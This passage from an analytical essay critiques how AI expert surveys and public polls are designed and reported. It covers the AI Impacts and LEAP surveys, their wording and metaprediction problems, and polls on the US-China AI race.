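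The team used public information to compare 369 people who replied with 589 who did not. People in industry were 61 percent as likely to reply as the average person invited. The figure was 66 percent for women, 69 percent for researchers with at least a thousand citations and 84 percent for people in Asia. Most of these characteristics had little connection with the HLMI forecasts, but respondents who took their first degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others.

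Even that has little effect on the overall date. If 40 percent of the people invited belonged to the Asian group, then at 84 percent of the average response rate they would make up about 34 percent of the replies. Correcting for the missing 6 percentage points would move an average date by less than a year, a far smaller effect than that of the question's format.

Differences between respondents and nonrespondents are harder to check for opinions than for workplaces or citations, because nobody knows what the nonrespondents believe. AI Impacts notes that only 8 percent of respondents in 2023 had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10 percent about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This makes it unlikely that committed enthusiasts or worriers dominated the sample, but it is weaker evidence against a milder bias. In 2016, 8 percent also chose "a great deal",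 but another 31 percent chose "a lot", and there are no comparable answers from nonrespondents.

Such a bias would probably affect answers about extinction more than a difference in citations would. In 2023, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median risk of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent among those who had thought about it "little" or "very little". Thinking about the risk may lead people to take it more seriously, or people who already take it seriously may think about it more. If people who already take the risk seriously are also more willing to answer surveys, the published estimate is somewhat too high for the field as a whole.

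In *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, from October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies to critics. She argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is, and accepts some of the blame because the blog post on the 2022 survey was terse. In 2022, 738 people took part, but only 149 answered one version of the extinction question and 162 another, because AI Impacts had randomly assigned each question to a part of the sample to keep the survey short. Readers could easily mistake these low counts for a high refusal rate. In 2023, on average, 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it.

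This is a good reply to the objection that respondents picked the questions they cared about. It does not rule out bias from the absence of the 85 percent who never opened the survey or did not finish enough of it to count. The evidence against a large bias is better than it is for most expert surveys, including CFR's and the Atlantic Council's, but it is mainly that respondents and nonrespondents were similar in characteristics the researchers could look up.

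### Extinction as a percentage and as odds

AI Impacts also varied the wording of its question about extinction. Each respondent saw one of three versions, all of which asked for the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. These are the results for 2023:

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
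| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version describes only one way AI advances could cause such a catastrophe. Another is a war fought with AI-designed weapons that remain fully under human control. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, yet respondents gave it a higher probability. The means differ by about 3 points, more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, and the 2022 survey showed a gap in the same direction. Naming a specific cause may make the catastrophe easier to imagine and so seem more likely.

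*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a much larger difference than these. When the institute asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. In a follow-up, it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave the odds of some rare events as examples. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. Grace and colleagues note that for extinction caused by AI, answers to the two versions differed by a factor of nearly a million.

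The percentage format makes very small probabilities awkward to express. Most people answer in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1 percent, which is 150,000 times as large as 1 in 15 million. A person who only means "very unlikely" may write 1 or 5. The examples in the follow-up, by contrast, could have led people to give lower probabilities. If someone reads that a kind of fatal accident has odds of one in a million and feels that extinction must be rarer, she will choose a larger X without having a particular estimate in mind. Her answer then depends heavily on which accidents the organisers listed.

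The follow-up both changed the answer format and added the examples, so it does not show which change had the larger effect. To separate them, the institute would need four groups, using percentages or odds, each with and without the examples. The experiment also cannot show which answer is closer to the true risk. It does show that most of these graduates had no firm estimate, since hardly anyone who believed the chance was 5 percent would accept 1 in 15 million as the same estimate.

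AI researchers might be less easily swayed. The institute's staff expect a smaller effect among experts, and Grace and colleagues suggest that expertise and quantitative training could reduce it. People who work with probabilities every day know that 1 percent is very different from one in a million. Grace and colleagues add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, so a few examples of rare events would be unlikely to lower their answers radically. This second argument is weaker, because worried people may spend more time on the subject, and someone can think about a risk at length without comparing it with lightning strikes or plane crashes.

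Nobody appears to have tested the expectation on AI researchers. AI Impacts asked them for probabilities, years or answers on verbal scales, but not for odds. The test would need only one more random split in the next survey. If odds and examples lowered the researchers' median by a factor of ten, a far smaller effect than the one among graduates, the widely quoted 5 percent would become 0.5 percent.

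The HLMI forecasts are less exposed to this problem because their probabilities mostly lie between 10 and 90 percent. In that range, a percentage is a natural way to answer, and answers cannot differ by six orders of magnitude.

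## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: forecasting what other experts will say

AI Impacts mostly surveyed different researchers each time, and several of its questions had no fixed rules for deciding later whose forecast was right. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid both problems with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since June 2025 it has sent the same people five or six questions roughly every month, and it plans to continue for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and reports the first three waves of answers.

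One of the panel's headline results was described as a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The panellists had actually predicted that 23 percent of the panel would vote for rapid progress in 2030. The institute corrected the description about three weeks after publication, but the answers remain hard to interpret.

### Recruiting a panel and keeping it

LEAP is meant to include the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. The institute compiled lists of highly cited computer scientists and economists, authors of top-rated conference papers, technical staff at AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. It added people whom Time magazine had named among the most influential in AI, and let invitees suggest others. In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. The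 panel also has 60 superforecasters, who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the US public, most of whom had put a lot of effort into the institute's previous studies.

Of the 4,013 experts eventually on the lists, 280 (7 percent) completed a survey. The other 59 panellists probably joined through referrals. The response rate was 11 percent for policy researchers and under 4 percent for people in industry. AI Impacts got a 15 percent response rate in 2023, but for a single 16-minute survey. LEAP's experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, give written reasons for each forecast and earn $2,000 for a full year.

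Some groups were much more willing to join than others. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on the dangers of AI, made up 14 percent of those invited and 28 percent of those who answered the first survey. For employees of the top AI labs, the figures were 18 and 8 percent. The institute corrects for this by weighting the answers, which roughly doubles the influence of each lab employee, and Murphy and colleagues found that the overall results hardly changed. But weighting only adjusts the balance between groups, so it wouldn't correct the results if the lab employees who joined are more cautious than the colleagues who ignored the invitation.

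Each wave has a theme. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers the fourth wave, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth. Some panellists drop out. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23 percent between the first and second waves, but by only 4 percent between the second and third.

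The main advantage of a panel is that the same people can answer the same question again, and the institute also plans to repeat some questions each year. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares only people who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes can't be explained by a new mix of respondents or new wording, as changes in the Atlantic Council's yearly figures might be. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point.

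### Slow, moderate or rapid

In the first wave, panellists read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. A capability counted only if AI could do the task about as cheaply and reliably as a professional could in 2025, but it did not matter whether anyone used it. These are some of the details:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
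| Freelance software work | About half of the jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | Almost all jobs that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept and edit as usual | Novels of Pulitzer Prize quality |
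| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

The panellists then predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for the progress made by the end of 2030. The institute will ask the panel to choose in December 2030 and compare the votes with the predictions. The panellists' answers are therefore metapredictions, forecasts of what other respondents will say rather than of what will happen.

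The average expert predicted 28 percent for slow progress, 49 percent for moderate and 23 percent for rapid. Superforecasters predicted 14 percent for rapid progress, and the public predicted 26 percent.

In the original edition, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert "thinks there is a 23% chance" of a world that most closely resembles the rapid scenario. In a footnote, they described the question as one about the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. The actual question, which appeared only in an appendix, was about the proportion of panellists who would choose each one.

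### Three questions that sound alike

One critic illustrated the difference with a panel of 57 people. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. If it happens, she expects 49 of the 57 panellists to say "rapid". If it does not, she expects 13 to say so anyway, because some people are easily impressed. Her beliefs lead to these answers:

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
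| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 23% |
| What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 37% or 23%, depending on how the institute scores it |

Her answers to the two questions about probability agree only because she is sure that the panel will recognise rapid progress if it happens. Suppose she instead thought that "rapid" had a 90 percent chance of being the most common choice if progress was rapid and a 20 percent chance if it was not. She would then give "rapid" a 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36 percent chance of being the most common choice, while still giving rapid progress itself a 23 percent chance.

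The question about the panel's percentage is harder, because she expects either 49 votes or 13 and must name a single number. Murphy and colleagues score such estimates by squared error, the square of the distance between the prediction and the result. This penalises large misses heavily, and the answer with the lowest expected penalty is the mean:

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3,

or about 21 panellists, which is 37 percent of 57. If the institute used the plain distance instead, known as absolute error, her best answer would be the median of her expectations. That is 13 panellists, or 23 percent, because she thinks 13 votes more likely than 49. It matches her 23 percent chance of rapid progress only by coincidence. The critic's published answers, 20 and 11 panellists, are slightly too low, but the argument does not depend on them.

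The published 23 percent is weak evidence about the chance of rapid progress. Suppose a respondent assigns probability *p* to rapid progress. She expects a share *r* of the panel to say "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a share *n* to say so if it is not. If predictions are scored by squared error, her best prediction is *s* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*n*, so *p* = (*s* − *n*)/(*r* − *n*). The table applies this formula to a prediction of 23 percent.

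| Say "rapid" if progress is rapid | Say "rapid" if it is not | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 86% (49 of 57) | 23% (13 of 57) | About 0% |
| 60% | 10% | 26% |
| 46% | 0% | 50% |

The institute's original description is correct for someone who expects the panel to be unanimous and right. Someone with the beliefs in the example would predict 23 percent only if they thought rapid progress was almost impossible.

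In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) made the same point with elections and volcanoes. A forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning. Similarly, the percentage of volcanologists who say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted will be close to 0 or 100. Bouchard concluded that someone who sees a 51 percent chance of an eruption should forecast 100. That is the best answer if forecasts are scored by absolute error, but under squared error the best answer is 51, the same as the forecaster's probability. The institute's reading therefore works only in cases like the volcano, where everyone will agree on what happened. There is much less agreement about AI. Some panellists apparently thought in 2025 that the slow scenario had already come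 true, while Bouchard thought that scenario was close to human-level AI.

Few respondents are likely to have made such a calculation. Many may have given their own probability of each scenario instead, and they would not have noticed the error from the answer format, because probabilities and vote shares both add up to 100 percent. In the discussion below Bouchard's article, one of the panel's forecasters admitted to having described the question as being about the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. The institute had already dropped another question, on AI in schools, because respondents read it in opposite ways.

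By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected its report, writing that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but nobody can tell how many respondents answered the question as written.

The correction also weakens two comparisons. Murphy and colleagues had compared the 23 percent with predictions by the heads of AI companies, some of whom expected human-level AI before 2030. Their conclusion that the panel was more cautious than these executives does not depend on the scenario question, because they had other evidence, such as the panel's median forecast that white-collar employment would grow by 2 percent by 2030. They also called the question one of the few on which the public expects faster progress than experts. But the public was predicting how the panel would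 vote, and someone who expects little from AI may still think that AI experts will be enthusiastic about it.

### What happened when the institute asked for probabilities

The institute used the same three scenarios in a survey about the economy that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match. Respondents were still forecasting a panel's judgment, but they gave a probability rather than a share of votes. The survey began before the criticism appeared, so it was not a response to that criticism.

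| Group | LEAP: share of the panel that will choose "rapid" | Later survey: chance that a panel will judge "rapid" the best match |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 14% | 12.6% |
| Public | 26% | 18.1% |
| Experts | 23% (four fields) | 14.0% (economists only) |

All the figures are lower in the later survey. This fits the change in wording, because someone who considers rapid progress unlikely may still expect a few panellists to vote for it. But the surveys differed in more than wording. They had different respondents, and the later one took eight hours to complete on average, which may attract a different sort of person and gives everyone longer to think. The gap of less than two points for superforecasters could easily be unrelated to the wording.

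Connacher Murphy, LEAP's first author, replied to Bouchard that the institute was testing framing effects within the panel and would publish more about this. It does not seem to have published the results yet.

### Is the slow scenario slow?

Bouchard's original complaint was about the scenarios. In the slow one, AI can do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, write songs as good as a major label's and resolve most customer complaints, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard considered this "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". No scenario had AI hardly improving after 2025. Calling so much progress "slow" could also make the moderate scenario look like the natural middle and lead respondents to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

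Murphy replied that respondents were to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covers any world with less progress. This makes the list logically complete but does not address the concern about the label. Someone who expects AI to stagnate would also give the same answer as someone who expects every detail of the slow scenario to come true. Murphy accepted that the report should have mentioned the "best matching" condition when it presented the results.

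Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, offered a different defence. If respondents had found the slow scenario far too ambitious, they should have predicted that most panellists would choose it, but on average they predicted that only 28 percent would. Bouchard answered that the label might have produced this low figure, so a single version of the question cannot reveal the effect of its wording. Bouchard is right about this, because although the figure makes it less likely that many experts saw the slow scenario as out of reach, it cannot show how they would have answered if the list had included a lower option. The institute could test this by giving half of the panel a fourth scenario, "little change since 2025". With 1,400 members of the public, it could detect even a modest effect.

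Murphy also defended the question's length and its focus on the panel's votes. Every extra scenario makes a survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. The institute had tested versions with a section on current capabilities but dropped it. Asking respondents to predict votes lets the institute score their answers in 2030 and reward accuracy, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was in fact rapid.

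These are good reasons to ask about votes, but the institute could also have asked panellists for their own probability of each scenario. The next question in the same wave, on AI's impact by 2040, asked directly for probabilities. The institute told panellists that it would never score that question because the subject was too subjective, and offered prizes for the best explanations instead. It could have handled a question about the scenarios in the same way. The panellists had already read three pages describing them, so one more line asking for probabilities would have added little work.

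The vote also depends on who will be on the panel. Respondents learned that 40 percent of the panellists were computer scientists and 10 percent economists. Among the experts who took part in the first three waves, the shares were 22 and 20 percent. The institute promised to recruit a panel with the original mix if the composition changed significantly. The change in mix may not matter much, because Murphy and colleagues found few differences between the forecasts of the four professions.

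Events in 2026 have made the slow scenario look less ambitious, at least for work done on a computer. In May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, according to a test by the evaluator METR, cited by the Forecasting Research Institute. By the end of the year, the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In the slow scenario, AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems". But in September, according to Live Science, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. LEAP's median expert had given AI a 10 percent chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by the end of 2027.

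Bouchard noted, however, that forecasters on the site Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032, and robotics was also the limitation that LEAP's own panellists agreed on most. If software keeps advancing quickly while robots lag, the world of 2030 could resemble the rapid scenario in one row of the table above and the slow scenario in another. Panellists would then have to decide how much weight to give each row, and they could vote differently even if they agreed on all the facts.

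None of this shows whether the missing option affected the answers, because even a scenario that turns out to be realistic could have influenced people who doubted it in 2025.

### AGI by 2050, if it comes this century

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, if it did. The median expert answered 80 percent and 2050, and the median superforecaster answered 80 percent and 2047.

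The year is the answer to a conditional question, and leaving out the condition makes AGI seem closer than the experts said. The Forecasting Research Institute itself does so in a heading, which refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". That sounds like even odds by 2050. But the experts gave even odds only for the case in which AGI arrives this century, and they saw a 20 percent chance that it would not. Multiplying their conditional figures by 0.8 gives the overall chance:

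| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

By this calculation, the overall chance does not reach 50 percent until the late 2050s. The calculation is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers, but the condition clearly moves the date by several years. For superforecasters, the overall chance by 2047 is also about 40 percent.

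The definition also pushes the date back. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The date therefore depends on the last occupation in which AI meets this standard. If AI outperformed nearly all programmers, lawyers and accountants but not a diplomat at the 90th percentile, it would not be AGI. In a footnote, the institute summarises the milestone as beating top human performance on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which would allow whole occupations to lag behind. The question is also another metaprediction, so the date is the year in which most panellists will accept that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

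LEAP's milestone is easier to reach than HLMI, which also covers physical work and allows no exceptions. Yet LEAP's experts gave a later date than the AI Impacts survey's 2047, even though they answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. The two surveys had different respondents, so this comparison proves little on its own. But LEAP defines its milestone in terms of occupations, and asking about occupations also produced much later dates in the AI Impacts surveys.

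The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, expects much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reports that every author thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions, because AI research is a single occupation, while LEAP's AGI must master all the non-physical ones.

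But the AI Futures Project also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is roughly as demanding as LEAP's, although it doesn't require a commercial product, a cost limit or a panel's agreement. LEAP's experts put the overall chance of their milestone at only about 20 percent by 2039. The extra conditions are unlikely to explain so large a gap, so most of it must come from who was forecasting and when. The AI Futures Project is a small team whose members work together and share a view of how AI could speed up its own development, while LEAP averages hundreds of people from four professions. The team also forecast half a year later, just after sharply shortening its timelines. Before that, even its most aggressive author gave only a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to replace the best AI researchers before 2029.

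## Public polls and experiments on a US-China AI race

Surveys about the United States and China often describe AI as a race. The word could affect answers, because whoever slows down in a race expects to lose. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested three messages about an "AI arms race" on 2,000 American adults. They published the results in January 2019 through the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. One message slightly reduced support for military AI, and the other two had no detectable effect.

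### Three messages and a control group

All the respondents first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning, with both countries spending billions on AI for uses such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda. The control group read nothing more. The other groups each read one further message, printed in full in GovAI's *Appendix B*:

- The nationalist message said that some military and technology leaders wanted far more government spending on AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a US security official, who wrote that China had "assembled the basic components required for winning" the race.
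- The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military systems they could not control, with accidents that could involve nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk calling competition over AI the "most likely cause of World War Three".
- The common humanity message repeated the warning about accidents word for word. It ended with Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but that researchers could also use it for good.

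Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements, shown in random order, on a scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2), with an "I don't know" option. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so that it "doesn't fall behind China's, even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

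| Message | People | Agree with military investment | Change in mean score | Agree with cooperation | Change in mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49% | – | 49% | – |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | −0.08 | 46% | −0.09 |
| War risk | 493 | 46% | −0.17 | 50% | +0.05 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | −0.01 | 51% | +0.04 |

The changes in the table are calculated from the published answers, with each "I don't know" counted as the average score. Zhang and Dafoe treated such answers the same way, according to GovAI's *Appendix A*. Each change has a margin of error of about 0.14 points, or slightly more after allowing for the weighting. Only the effect of the war-risk message on military investment exceeds its margin.

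GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports this effect as a 27 percent decrease in agreement, but the share who agreed fell by only 3 percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent. The 27 percent appears to be the relative fall in the mean score, from 0.61 to 0.45, which depends on how the researchers numbered the five answers. If they had numbered them from 1 to 5, the mean would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or by less than 5 percent.

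The effect is also uncertain, with a 95 percent range of about 0.03 to 0.30 points. Zhang and Dafoe made six comparisons (three messages and two statements), and with that many, chance alone would produce at least one gap this large nearly one time in ten. The common humanity message contained the same warning about uncontrollable weapons, yet it hardly changed support for military investment. Musk's mention of a world war may explain the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have offset the warning, but part of the effect could be chance.

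The null result for the nationalist message is more informative. The message argued for investment, but its readers were, if anything, slightly less supportive of investment than the control group, and the margin of error allows an increase of only about 0.06 points. However, the experiment could have missed a drop in support for cooperation of as much as 0.23 points, which is larger than the estimated effect of the war-risk message on investment.

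### Even the control group read about an arms race

The experiment measures how reading more about an arms race affects people who have just read about one. It cannot measure the effect of calling the situation a race, because every group read that description and both statements repeated it. To measure that effect, the control group would have to read about American and Chinese investment in AI and then judge statements, with no mention of a race in either the text or the statements.

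Many people in the control group may have read most of the war-risk message. In another part of the questionnaire, respondents rated five challenges chosen at random from a list of 13. One of the 13 was preventing a US-China arms race from escalating, and its description included the same warning about accidents and nuclear weapons. It was seen by 766 respondents, or 38 percent. If the questionnaire followed the order of the appendix, they saw it before the experiment. That would make the control group more like the war-risk group and the measured effect too small.

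Later researchers have also written the race into their questions. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asks how likely an AI arms race between the US and China is to lead to direct military conflict. A respondent who doubts that there is a race has to factor that doubt into her answer. Another item asks how likely a country's advantage in AI is to create an imbalance of power that favours authoritarianism. This question doesn't mention a race, but its follow-up asks how much "losing an AI race" would affect society.

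No experiment seems to have tested how race wording changes the survey answers of policy experts or officials. Evidence about the public since 2019 comes mostly from ordinary polls, which cannot isolate the effect of a phrase. America's New Majority Project, for example, concludes that the threat of Chinese leadership in AI can reduce support for restrictions at home. It reports that a plurality of Americans consider Chinese leadership a greater risk to their safety than rapid AI development in the United States. That ranking doesn't show whether thinking about China changed anyone's view of restrictions.

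### China by three to one or America by two to one

Two polls from mid-2026 produced opposite results on which country Americans think is ahead in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), respondents who called China more advanced outnumbered those who chose the United States by three to one. But in *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, Chen (2026) reports a poll by the London consultancy Public First in which Americans put their own country ahead by about two to one.

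The table compares these polls with three others. The exact wording of Pew Research Center's questions comes from its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The ten-year question is from *US–China technological competition* by the Lowy Institute, a think tank that polls Australians. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) covers the importance of leadership, not who has it.

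| Poll and sample | Question | Time frame | Answers offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018, 2,000 US adults | How the US (half the sample) or China (the other half) rates in "AI research and development" compared with other industrialised countries | Present | Best in the world, above average, average, below average, don't know | Best or above average: US 46%, China 53% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026, 3,488 US adults | Which country is "more advanced" when it comes to "developing artificial intelligence" | Present | US, China, about equally advanced, not sure | US 12%, China 36%, equal 18%, not sure 33% |
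| Public First, 2026, over 18,000 people in 15 countries | Which country is ahead in "AI capability and innovation" (Chen's description) | Present | – | Among Americans: US 51%, China 24% |
| Lowy Institute, Australians | Which country will be "more advanced at developing and using the world’s most important technologies" | Ten years ahead | A list of countries | – |
| RAND, spring 2025, 2,000 US adults | How important it is for the US to be "the world leader in AI development and use" | Present | 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest) | 6 or higher: 72% |
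| Pew Research Center, June 2026, same sample | How important, "if at all", it is for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI | Present | Five steps from "extremely" to "not at all" important | Extremely or very important: 43% |

Different answer options alone cannot explain why Pew and Public First disagree. In Pew's poll, 51 percent chose "about equally advanced" or "not sure". Even if Pew had removed both options and all of those people had picked the United States, China would still have had 36 percent, compared with 24 percent in Public First's poll.

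Differences in who was polled don't obviously explain the gap either. Pew found that chatbot users were more likely than others to name the United States, so the results could differ if one poll reached more people who use AI. But even among chatbot users, only 16 percent named the United States, while 36 percent named China. Men, women, Republicans and Democrats all put China ahead too. For the sample to explain the gap, Public First's respondents would have to be unusual in some other way.

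A change in opinion over time is unlikely to explain the gap, because newspapers reported Public First's results only a week before Pew began its survey. What each poll asked about may have mattered more. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that Americans saw their country as the "dominant AI superpower". An American could think that Chinese developers are more advanced and still regard the United States as dominant because of its chips, wealth or military. If Public First's questionnaire also referred to dominance or superpowers, it asked about something broader than Pew did.

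Pew asked respondents who is "more advanced", but reported the result in slightly different wording, with a chart title saying that more Americans think China is "the leader". A country can lead in sales or influence without having the most advanced technology, so the two phrases do not always mean the same thing.

Comparisons between countries in Public First's poll are easier to interpret, assuming everyone answered the same question. Fifty-one percent of Americans but only 23 percent of Germans put the United States ahead. China came first in 11 of the 15 countries, including Canada, Poland, Brazil and Nigeria (GZERO Media, 2026). The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. Differences in translation or recruitment might explain a few points, but they are unlikely to explain the whole 28-point gap between Americans and Germans.

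Press accounts of this poll also differ. Constantin (2026), in *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, reports that "a clear majority" in each of the 11 countries put China ahead. Chen reports that at least 40 percent did so in Canada, Britain and France, so China may have led the United States there without a majority.

GovAI's 2018 figures can favour either country, depending on which answers are counted. Ten percent of those asked about the United States called it the best in the world, compared with 7 percent for China. When "best in the world" and "above average" are combined, China leads by 53 to 46 percent. On the full four-point scale, GovAI's *Appendix C* gives China a small but statistically significant advantage of 0.08 points (standard error 0.03). No respondent compared the two countries directly, so these figures do not measure how many people thought China was ahead.

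Unlike Pew's question, Lowy's covers all important technologies, includes their use as well as their development, and has a ten-year horizon. As with the Atlantic Council's question about technological innovation, respondents could base their answers on technologies other than AI. An Australian who thinks America has the best AI today might also choose China because she expects it to adopt new inventions faster. A difference between Pew's and Lowy's results would therefore be weak evidence that Americans and Australians disagree.

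### How important is it to lead?

RAND, a US research organisation, draws a stronger conclusion than its importance scale supports. It asks whether the public shares the US government's view of AI as a contest that America must win, and calls the answer "a resounding yes". The main evidence is that 72 percent of respondents rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern at 6 or higher when asked how they would feel if China led.

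Pew's figure of 43 percent looks far lower, but mostly because Pew combines fewer of the possible answers. The shares are similar when the cut-offs are closer:

| How much counts as important | RAND, 2025 | Pew, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the highest answer | 37% (score of 10) | 22% ("extremely") |
| The top two answers | 44% (9 or 10) | 43% ("extremely" or "very") |
| Everything above a low rating | 72% (6 or higher) | 77% (at least "somewhat") |

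The shares of people choosing the highest answer still differ by 15 points. Some people may be more willing to pick the top of a numerical scale than to call something "extremely important", though opinions may also have changed during the year between the polls. Either way, RAND's main problem is still that calling something important is not the same as supporting a race.

Respondents who rate each goal separately can give 10 out of 10 to American leadership, safe AI and good relations with China, so such scales often fail to show which goals matter most to them. GovAI's respondents rated the importance of managing 13 AI challenges from 0 to 3, and all 13 averages fell between 2.47 and 2.62. One of the challenges was preventing a US-China arms race from escalating, which 56 percent called "very important". By RAND's reasoning, the public would firmly support both winning the race and preventing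 it from escalating.

People can also want their country to lead without wanting it to hurry. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans held that view in an AP-NORC poll. Together with Pew's 77 percent, this implies that at least 41 percent hold both views, if opinions did not change much between June and October. Some of them may want the United States to lead so that it can set the rules, and others may prefer an American lead at any speed.

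Pew also gave respondents no "not sure" option on importance, although people interviewed by phone could volunteer that they didn't know. Almost everyone picked one of the five steps on the scale. When Pew asked which country is more advanced, it did offer "not sure", and a third of respondents chose it. Some of them may have had no firm view on whether it mattered who was ahead, and "somewhat important" would have been a natural choice for them.

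### What people would give up to stay ahead

Questions that make people weigh AI leadership against safety are a better test of support for a race. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reported on a September Politico poll that found Americans split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. In the same poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility of such a disaster.

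Opinion could have shifted in those five months, but the two polls also described the choice differently. "Stricter rules" sounds like a benefit, with the loss of the lead only a possible side effect, while "slow down" describes a sacrifice that leads more directly to falling behind. A voter who wants companies to test their models before release might choose the rules in April and reject the slowdown in September without changing her mind.

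TIME reported an earlier poll in which a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing China to build ever more powerful AI without domestic regulation. That is an extreme version of the race, and someone could reject it and still want fewer rules than the country has now. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) covers a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition whose members include artists whose work AI threatens. The coalition's interest is a reason to look closely at which guardrails respondents had in mind, though it does not make the result wrong. The popularity of guardrails also does not show whether people would choose them over American leadership, since many may support both.

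These polls suggest that support for American leadership weakens when it requires a tradeoff, though how much depends on the tradeoff. None of them justifies RAND's claim that the public wants to make winning the race a top national priority.

### Rivalry with China or the value of the technology?

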